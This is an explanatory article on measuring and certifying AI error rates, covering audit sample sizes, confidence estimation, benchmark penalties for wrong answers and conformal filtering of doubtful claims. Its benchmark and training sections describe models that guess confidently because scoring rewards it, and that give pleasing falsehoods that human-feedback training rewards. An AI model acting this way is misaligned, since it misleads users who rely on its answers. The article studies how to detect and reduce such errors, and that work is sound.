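Certifying a limit on the error rate takes a minimum number of labeled answers, even if none of them is wrong. Suppose a guardrail accepts some of a model's answers, and an auditor checks n of the accepted ones and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 10 percent, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2 percent for 28 answers and 4.7 percent for 29. So an auditor who finds no errors in 29 accepted answers can certify, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is at most 10 percent. Certifying a limit of 5 percent takes 59 answers without an error.

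For the set of 489 contracts on which LOTUS failed, the calibration sample was 10 percent, or about 49 documents. Even a clean random sample of that size is too small, because a 95 percent target requires 59.

The betting test is closely related. If a player stakes everything each time (λ = 1 ÷ m), each agreement multiplies the total by 1 ÷ 0.9, and the total reaches 20 after 29 agreements, but one disagreement leaves the player with nothing. BARGAIN caps the stake, which raises the minimum to 38 agreements but means the test can still pass after a disagreement.

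Errors are likely in practice, and each one raises the number of cases required. The general rule comes from the exact binomial test. An error rate of at most α is certified at failure probability γ if

P(a binomial count with n cases and error rate α is no larger than the number of errors found) ≤ γ

For a 10 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, one error requires 46 cases and two require 61.

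A developer planning an audit doesn't know how many errors it will find. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate the chance that a system will pass, given its true error rate. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and the true rate is 5 percent, so the system should pass. With 29 cases, it passes only if the audit finds no errors, which happens 23 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the audit needs 179 cases. It then allows up to 11 errors, and the expected number is about 9.

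The 179 cases are all accepted answers. If the guardrail accepts one answer in four, an auditor who samples from all answers has to look at about 716 to get that many.

### Fifty promises at once

A system can be certified as a whole even though it performs badly on one group, as happened with patients who died in hospital. So a developer may want a separate guarantee for every type of contract or every tool that an AI agent uses. For all the guarantees to hold together with 95 percent confidence, the developer has to divide the 5 percent failure probability among the groups. With 50 groups, each gets 0.1 percent, and even a group with no observed errors needs 66 cases instead of 29.

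Priye and colleagues give the number of accepted cases that each group needs for an 80 percent chance of certification, again with a limit of 10 percent:

| Groups | True error rate | Cases per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The number of cases needed per group grows slowly with the number of groups, but the total grows quickly because every group needs its own cases. The gap between the true error rate and the limit has a much larger effect on the number needed per group. At a true error rate of 9 percent, the gap is one percentage point instead of five. This by itself raises the number of cases about 25 times, because the number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap. Errors are also more variable at the higher rate, which accounts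 for most of the remaining increase. A system that barely meets its limit may be safe enough, but proving this can take an impractical number of cases.

An 80 percent chance for each group also means about ten of the 50 will fail to get a certificate, even though all of them should get one. The chance that all 50 succeed is about 1 in 70,000 if the groups are independent. A guardrail that requires a certificate will send the groups without one to the fallback.

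Developers can merge groups to pool their labels, but the merged group may no longer mean anything to users. For example, a certificate for an arbitrary mixture of requests would be of little use to someone who wanted to know whether a conversational assistant could set alarms. Priye and colleagues tested merging on requests to such an assistant, drawn from 18 scenarios. When they allowed merges only within a scenario, the share of requests that the certified system could answer was 17 to 25 percentage points lower than when they merged groups purely by reliability.

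Another option is to give a larger share of the failure probability to groups that are close to certification, which keeps the overall guarantee intact. In Priye and colleagues' simulations, this increased the share of cases answered by 3.8 percentage points on average when the true error rates were known, and by 1.1 points when the developer had to estimate them.

Better models help more than either method. For a language model that called software tools, the guardrail could certify every call at a 70 percent precision target but almost none at 90 percent. A stronger classifier of abusive comments could still answer most cases at the 90 percent target.

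### When the archive grows

A certificate for 10,000 contracts doesn't cover the 500 that arrive next month, because the system could not have sampled them. Hou and colleagues point out that a cascade's cheap model scores every new document anyway, so its scores are a useful warning signal. If they start to look different, the system can get new labels and reset its thresholds.

Priye and colleagues found limits to such repairs. They certified a system that sorts requests to an assistant, then raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30 percent. The precision of its accepted answers fell to 75 percent. Reweighting the old labels with the correct new proportions restored precision to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests.

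Changes in the correct answers were harder to handle, because the requests looked the same as before and their scores did not reveal the change. When the researchers altered the relation between requests and answers by 5 percent, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91 percent but roughly halved the share of requests answered. At 10 percent, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring usually missed smaller changes. With 2,000 labelled checks, it detected a 2.5 percent change only 11 percent of the time.

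## Factual questions put to chat models

A person who asks a chat model about a tax deadline usually has only one question and nothing to check the answer against, whereas a lawyer who filters an archive with AI can have people label a sample of the documents and measure the error rate before relying on the rest. Chat models seldom give the probability that an answer is right unless asked. Their best-known failure is the hallucination, a plausible but false statement.

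### Four ways to obtain a confidence

A language model writes one token (word fragment) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can be used directly as the model's confidence in answer B. In free text, the same calculation gives the probability of a particular wording. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and would write "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.3 and "Sydney" with probability 0.2. The most likely text has a probability of only 0.5, although the model would name Canberra with probability 0.8. Longer texts also tend to have lower probabilities, since ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35.

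Training can also distort these probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart showing that the probabilities OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched its success rates after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but matched them less closely after reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes overconfidence partly to fine-tuning that sharpens the probabilities and partly to training on human feedback, which rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. A developer who has questions with known answers can correct the probabilities with temperature scaling.

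A simpler method is to ask the model to write its confidence, such as "85 percent", next to its answer. This takes almost no extra computation and works in any chat window. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested this on 100 quiz questions with two model families. The AUROC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.956 for one and 0.937 for the other. These are good results, but the models made only nine and eight errors, so moving one error from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by more than 0.1.

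The stated confidence also depended on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same answers with equivalent prompts, the confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4 to 9 percent of the answers. A guardrail at that threshold would have released or withheld those answers depending only on the phrasing.

Other models do much worse. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found a correlation of only 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy in ten open-weight models. Their models were small, and they asked for the confidence before the answer instead of alongside it. Either difference could explain the gap. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) also questions whether stated confidence reflects the reasoning that precedes it. The researchers masked increasing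 shares of the reasoning of two models that handle both images and text. Stated confidence fell only modestly as they masked more of the reasoning, then rose again when they masked all of it.

A system can also ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Simple text matching fails here, because ten differently worded answers may all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal described in *Nature* in 2024, solves this by first grouping answers that imply each other. It then computes

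semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

If all ten answers mean "1912", there is one group and the entropy is 0. If six mean "1912", three "1913" and one "1915", the entropy is 0.90. The method needs no labelled questions, but it multiplies the computation required by the number of repeats.

A developer can also train a predictor, called a probe, to predict whether the model's answer is right. The probe uses the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a question, and can be as simple as a weighted sum of them. It requires access to the model's internals and many questions with known answers, from which it learns which activation patterns accompany right answers.

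### Answers that are consistently wrong

Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Checking whether the answers agree would catch this error. They also asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, but the correct answer is 1. If it had answered 2 every time, the same check would have missed the error.

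Yax and colleagues measure agreement by output consistency, which for a question with M options is

output consistency = 1 − entropy of the model's probabilities ÷ ln M

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. If a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right. The model's accuracy on the question is 97 percent if that option is right and 1 percent if it is wrong.

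In Meyer and colleagues' test, three repeated answers all supported the original wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 and 0.790 for the two models, well below that of their stated confidence, and combining the two measures brought no reliable gain.

Token probabilities share this weakness, since a model gives the same answer every time when its probability is concentrated on that answer. If many web pages repeat a mistake, a model can learn it as strongly as a fact. Yax and colleagues conclude that some confident errors may be undetectable from inside the model. One advantage of a probe is that it is trained on questions paired with the right answers.

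### What confidence training teaches

Yax and colleagues tested how far that advantage extends. They used multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options, and calculated the probability that each model gave to the right option. They then trained a probe, together with small adjustments to the model's weights, to predict that probability before the model answered, minimising squared error. They kept whole topics out of the training questions so that the test covered new ones.

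The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 for stated numbers to 0.73 for a trained probe, and it improved for every model and dataset. (An untrained probe gives arbitrary results, so the first figure uses stated numbers instead.) But the trained confidence followed accuracy closely only on the arithmetic questions, where the new topics resembled the old ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency on four-option arithmetic, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 on medical questions. The model reliably chose a wrong option on many medical questions, and the trained confidence was far too high on these. It never fell below 25 percent, the success rate of random choice.

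The researchers then tested every trained model on every dataset. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic and consistency elsewhere. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency everywhere, even on new topics from their own dataset. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the trained confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy, though with a lot of scatter (a correlation of 0.49).

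Training therefore seems to teach the model to report how concentrated its answers are, a skill that works on any subject and appears early in training. The model also seems to learn how often it is right on particular kinds of question, but this knowledge doesn't carry over to other kinds. A guardrail that uses the model's reported confidence would tend to stop inconsistent answers on any subject, but confident errors only on subjects close to the training questions.

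The study covered models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chat models, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. A correlation also doesn't measure whether confidence is too high or too low overall, since subtracting 20 points from every confidence score would leave the correlation unchanged.

A developer who has labelled questions from the intended use can instead calibrate from outside the model. Chicago Booth Review's *Is ChatGPT Confident About Its Answer or Just Bluffing?* (2025) describes a conformal method by Kim, O'Hagan and Ročková that groups questions on which a model does about equally well and gives each group its own sets of possible answers. They tested it on GPT-4o's diagnoses of skin conditions. The sets averaged 1.77 diagnoses for symptoms of psoriasis, but included every disease on the list for a rare disease with few distinguishing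 signs. The method can expose consistent errors because it compares the model's answers with the truth, but it needs labelled cases for every kind of question, and users ask a general chat model questions of every kind.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Even a model with a usable confidence estimate may not rely on it when deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing.

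Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, which would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, and a model cannot infer the ones it has not seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much remains unseen from the share of observations that occur exactly once. They prove a corresponding bound for language models. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

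Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests give no credit for that answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some false claims.

Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and abstaining scores zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 30, while Model B guesses and gets three of them right. Model B ranks higher, with 73 points to Model A's 70, even though it gave 27 false answers and Model A gave none.

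### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c and "I don't know" earns 0, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p > c ÷ (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets c ÷ (1 + c) = t, which gives

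c = t ÷ (1 − t)

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | −8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −170 |

(The paper's text gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Right-or-wrong marking is the case t = 0, so a benchmark that counts only right answers also sets an error limit, the loosest one possible.

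Some school examinations have used such penalties for years. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold with each question, and that the penalty should apply in the mainstream benchmarks developers compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would have too little influence. When the threshold is hidden, a model that seldom answers can score best under one penalty and a model that usually answers can score best under another. When it is stated, one model can score best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

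An examiner can check for this behaviour without asking the model to state its confidence. Suppose a model answers 80 questions when t is 0.5 but only 60 of them when t is 0.75. If it follows the rule, its confidence in the 20 answers it dropped was between 50 and 75 percent, so about 10 to 15 of them should have been right.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that hallucination has other causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations alongside the argument about scoring. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their judgments can reward pleasing falsehoods. Better benchmarks would not remove this pressure. Kalai and colleagues reply in part that training on human feedback has also reduced some false answers, such as common misconceptions. They offer theorems and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment showing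 that changing the scoring makes models hallucinate less.

The other explanation comes from a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. If errors are unavoidable, developers can only manage and disclose them. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes that the model has to answer, while the program may abstain. But the program is nearly useless, so the practical question is how many right answers a developer must give up to avoid wrong ones.

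Kalai and colleagues point out that web search does not eliminate the problem. Right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive, and search does not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters.

Critics could also call the thresholds arbitrary, since the harm of a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues concede this but argue that a stated threshold allows fair comparison even if the examiner picked it at random. They also accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories that don't capture the size of an error or milder signals of doubt, such as hedging or asking the user a question.

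A more serious problem is that the penalty changes only the incentive to answer. A model that gives a false answer with 95 percent confidence will still give it at a threshold of 0.75, and losing three points doesn't identify its other confident errors. If Yax and colleagues' results extend to larger models, penalties in training would discourage uncertain guesses across many kinds of question, but would discourage confident errors mainly on familiar kinds.

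### Rewards based on proper scores

Developers can build the same incentive into training. Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as a benchmark does. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a different reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model states a confidence q with its answer and receives

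reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score. Statisticians call it a proper score because it rewards honest probabilities. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (p − q)²

The best choice is q = p, which earns p² on average. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 if the model states 60 percent, but only 0.24 if it states 95 percent. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

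This reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty. Multiplying their points by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. If the model answers whenever q is above t, averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the reward in the formula above. Training with this reward therefore amounts to giving the model the abstention test at every threshold at once.

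Damani and colleagues reported that, on both the training tasks and other tasks, their reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, while the ordinary reward made calibration worse. The improvement on other tasks doesn't show that the models had learned to detect confident errors, because simply reporting how consistent their answers were could also improve calibration.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration training from methods that rescale a finished score, such as temperature scaling. Training can change the answers as well as the confidence, so a developer has to test both again afterwards.

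### Abstention: AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. At its launch, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on that version.

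The current version, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 open questions, which models answer once and without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. The difference implies that about 12 percent of its answers were wrong and that it abstained or answered partially on about 9 percent. So when it did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4 percent.

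The choice of penalty can determine which model scores higher. A cautious model that is right on 55 percent of the questions and has a hallucination rate of 4 percent would be wrong on about 2 percent of the questions. Its net score would be 53, well below that of Fable 5.2. At t = 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, it would score 50 and Fable 5.2 about 43. Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if its instructions stated the heavier penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the prompt.

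The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A model that always abstains has a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on the list. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9 percent of questions on which it now abstains or answers partially, it would make no new errors, but its rate would rise from 57 to 100 percent. The company's overall index weights accuracy at 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate at 5 percent. By that formula, nine more right answers in every hundred would lower the two measures' combined contribution to the model's score from about 10.0 points to 8.8.

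Developers' own hallucination figures call for at least as much caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The model's reported hallucination rate was 4.2 percent in the first copy and 2 percent a few hours later, and its predecessor's fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

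### Calibration: Humanity's Last Exam

AA-Omniscience can't measure calibration directly because it doesn't record how confident models say they are. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, does record this. Its final set has 2,500 questions, according to Scale AI, one of its makers. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, says the stated confidence is used to calculate a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles the expected calibration error but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.

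When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80 percent and accuracy below 10 percent, so they must have stated confidences of around 90 percent on questions they nearly always got wrong.

That result doesn't apply to current models, which answer far more of the questions correctly. A model that states 95 percent confidence on every question has a calibration error of 87 percent if it gets 8 percent right, but only 25 percent if it gets 70 percent right, even though its confidence is equally uninformative. Calibration error on a fixed set of questions can therefore fall solely because the model answers more of them correctly. Determining whether the model has become better at flagging its errors requires a separate measure, such as the AUROC. Artificial Analysis scores HLE-Diamond, a revised version with 1,000 questions, for correctness alone.

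### Consistency: Full Fact and Humanity's First Exam

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chat models every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists the benchmark's five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. Transparency includes whether an answer communicates uncertainty, but the benchmark doesn't measure calibration because the models do not have to state a probability.

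Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the sensitive civic questions. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. More often, models presented outdated figures as current or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Repeating the question would not reveal such errors, since a model can give the same outdated figure every day. With 22 questions, the benchmark is better for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how often they occur.

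*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released on 24 November, measures consistency on much easier tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly in repeated runs. A model that is consistently wrong therefore fails, whereas it would get full confidence if confidence were measured by agreement among its answers.

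The top five of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right and could solve every family when given several tries. Under the strict rule, they passed 85.8 percent of families on average. Such a drop is partly expected, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time is right four times in a row only 89 percent of the time if its errors are independent. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The weakest model had a gap of 80 percentage points between the share of families it could solve with several tries and the share it solved every time.

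Visual tasks accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. These failure rates probably overstate how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts.

### How people use stated confidence

Calibrated confidence helps only if people use it to decide which answers to trust and which to check. By default, people seem to trust models too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people read models' explanations of their answers and estimate how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect each model's internal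 confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

How the doubt is worded also matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included first-person doubt such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, mainly because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

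Knowing better when to trust a model doesn't always lead people to better decisions. In a 2020 experiment with a conventional prediction model, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing people the model's confidence in each case made them rely on it more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. One likely reason is that people had little to add when the model was unsure.

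Suppose a model answers 90 percent of 50 easy questions and 50 percent of 50 hard ones correctly, and reports those percentages as its confidence. A person who always follows it gets 70 right. If the person alone would get 65 percent of each kind right, following the model on the easy questions and answering the hard ones alone raises the total to 77 or 78. But if the person alone would get 80 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones right, the same approach gets 70 right, no more than always following the model. To do better, the person needs a fallback that is more reliable on the hard questions, such as an official source or an expert.

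## Long factual texts and the removal of doubtful claims

A system can release or withhold a one-line answer as a whole, but a biography or a medical explanation may contain twenty statements. If each has a 97 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all twenty are right only 54 percent of the time. Withholding the whole text because of one doubtful date would waste the other nineteen statements. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting only the doubtful ones. Their method, conformal factuality, works in four steps:

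1. Split the text into claims, which are short statements that someone could check separately.
2. Give each claim a confidence score.
3. Delete every claim that scores below a threshold.
4. Merge the remaining claims into readable prose.

GPT-4 wrote, split and merged the texts in the experiments. It also helped to compute the most successful score, which measures how often a claim recurs when the model answers the same request five more times. If three of the new texts support a claim and two don't mention it, the claim scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. This applies the agreement check from the previous section to single claims, so a falsehood that the model repeats every time still gets a high score.

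The error limit applies to the whole text, which fails if it contains even one false claim. The developer chooses how often a text may fail. With an 80 percent target, at least 80 percent of the filtered texts should contain no false claims. This is much stricter than requiring 80 percent of the claims to be true.

### Setting the threshold with 19 texts

Suppose people have checked every claim in 19 calibration texts. For each text, the developer records the score of its highest-scoring false claim, because a threshold at that score removes every false claim in the text. Three texts have no false claims and go at the bottom of the list. The other 16 scores, in order, are

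0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.24, 0.30, 0.33, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.51, 0.56, 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.93

For an 80 percent target, the required rank is 0.8 × (19 + 1) = 16. With the three clean texts included, the 16th smallest value is 0.62, so the system keeps only claims that score above 0.62.

This threshold has at least an 80 percent chance of removing every false claim from a new text, provided the new text is exchangeable with the calibration texts. This follows from the rank argument for split conformal prediction.

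Now apply the threshold to an invented biography with five claims, the last of which is false:

| Claim about Ada Lindqvist | Score | 80% target (above 0.62) | 90% target (above 0.80) | 95% target (above 0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a Swedish botanist | 0.95 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| She studied alpine mosses | 0.84 | Keep | Keep | Delete |
| She taught at Uppsala | 0.66 | Keep | Delete | Delete |
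| She was born in 1874 | 0.58 | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| She won a royal medal in 1911 | 0.35 | Delete | Delete | Delete |

At the 80 percent target, the text becomes "Ada Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist who studied alpine mosses and taught at Uppsala." The system has removed the false claim about a medal, but also a correct birth year. At stricter targets, it removes more true claims but no more false ones. For any target above 95 percent, the required rank is 20, but there are only 19 texts, so the system has to delete everything.

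### The first experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three tasks: biographies, questions people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They checked the claims themselves using Google because they had found extensive errors in labels by paid crowd workers.

| Task | Answers without a false claim, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
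| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Google questions | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

They split each set of 50 answers in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. On average, the results closely matched the targets. Results for single splits had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 answers.

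The filter removed about half the claims from most biographies, but it removed nearly everything from a few. It reduced one about a Colombian high jumper to a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. In a mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one wrong. The filter removed the wrong step and left the other two, so the reader had one step to finish.

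### A different promise for each text

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addressed two weaknesses of the original method. The method's guarantee is an average over all texts, so it can fail for some topics, and the method deletes too many true claims.

For the first problem, they let the threshold depend on features of the question and answer, using a regression to estimate how high it must be for texts with those features. They tested this on GPT-3.5 biographies of people sampled from Wikipedia, with each person's page views as the feature. The failure rate varied with the page's popularity when they used a single threshold, but was close to the target at every level of popularity when the threshold could adjust. The system kept more claims about well-known people than about obscure ones, whom the model had less information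 about.

For the second problem, they combined four existing confidence scores, choosing the weights that kept the most claims. On medical questions with a 90 percent target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24 to 39 percent, a large improvement, though the filter still removed most of the text.

They therefore also tried setting how much of each answer to keep and letting the promise vary. For each answer, the system chooses a promise level that should preserve at least 70 percent of the claims, then reports that level to the user. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 percent promise required deleting nearly the whole answer, whereas a 63 percent promise preserved almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the promises ranged from 50 to 85 percent and closely matched how often the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims.

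With a 63 percent promise, more than a third of such answers still contain at least one unsupported claim, which is a weak assurance for medical advice. But users can judge from it how much to rely on the text, and a developer could release only answers with a promise of, say, 80 percent or more. Releasing only the narrowest intervals can break an ordinary conformal guarantee, as described earlier, but the danger is smaller here because Cherian and colleagues calibrate the promises separately within ranges five percentage points wide.

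Biographies were harder. When the researchers required zero false claims and tried to preserve most of the text, the guaranteed probability of meeting that requirement rarely exceeded 50 percent. In their main biography tests, they allowed up to three false claims per text. That could be acceptable for a list of holiday ideas, but a reader of a biography wouldn't know which claims to distrust.

### Empty answers

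An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims, so a system could meet any target by deleting every claim. Two 2026 studies show how much this matters for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a collection of documents and writes its answer from what it finds.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two older models on three sets of questions, with up to three rounds of search per question. With filtering at a 95 percent target, 96 to 97 percent of the answers counted as fully supported, compared with 56 to 76 percent without filtering. But the filtering kept only 4 to 31 percent of the claims and left 49 to 90 percent of the answers empty.

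A second study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), let the model decide when to search again and included a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Its results on real Google queries were:

| Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with text | Fully supported, counting empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
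| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% | 83% |
| 85% | 63% | 47% | 82% | 89% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 98% |

The last column follows from the two columns about answers with text:

share counted as supported = share empty + share with text × share of those fully supported

Out of 100 questions, the unfiltered system gives 65 fully supported answers and 35 with an unsupported claim. The 80 percent target leaves 62 fully supported answers, 17 with an unsupported claim and 21 empty ones. The 95 percent target leaves 15 fully supported answers, 2 with an unsupported claim and 83 empty ones. The 80 percent target is more useful unless unsupported claims are very harmful.

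The guarantee is also weaker for the answers that users see. A 95 percent target allows 5 failures in 100 questions. If only 17 of the 100 answers contain any text, 5 failures would be 29 percent of those 17.

Part of the loss at 95 percent comes from the small calibration sets. With 30 calibration answers, the required rank is 0.95 × 31 = 29.45, rounded up to 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim sets the threshold. The loss also depends on the questions. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-6 Luna kept 43 percent of its claims at the same target.

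The scores probably contribute as well. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by multiplying its similarity to a retrieved passage by that passage's similarity to the search query. A claim with the wrong year can be almost as similar to the passage as one with the right year, so a threshold that removes the wrong claim will often remove the right one too.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways to improve the scores. Giving the scoring model the reference document helped keep more true claims. They also tried small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. On biographies, the best of these matched or beat large language models, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation that one of those large models needed. At high targets, however, every scoring method kept few of the true claims.

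### Plausible falsehoods

The guarantee also requires the calibration texts to resemble the texts it is applied to. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims generated by GPT-4, then applied them to answers from other models. The share of answers without false claims often fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Developers who change the model that writes the answers may therefore need to label new calibration texts.

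They then replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test answers with false ones designed to resemble the model's own mistakes. The share of answers without false claims dropped sharply. Adding such falsehoods to the calibration texts in the same proportion let the system meet its target again, but left many more answers empty. The scores could not separate the planted claims from the true ones, so a threshold high enough to remove the planted claims also removed most of the true ones. The remedy also requires knowing how common the falsehoods will be, because the system still missed its target when calibration included too few.

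### Who decides which claims are true

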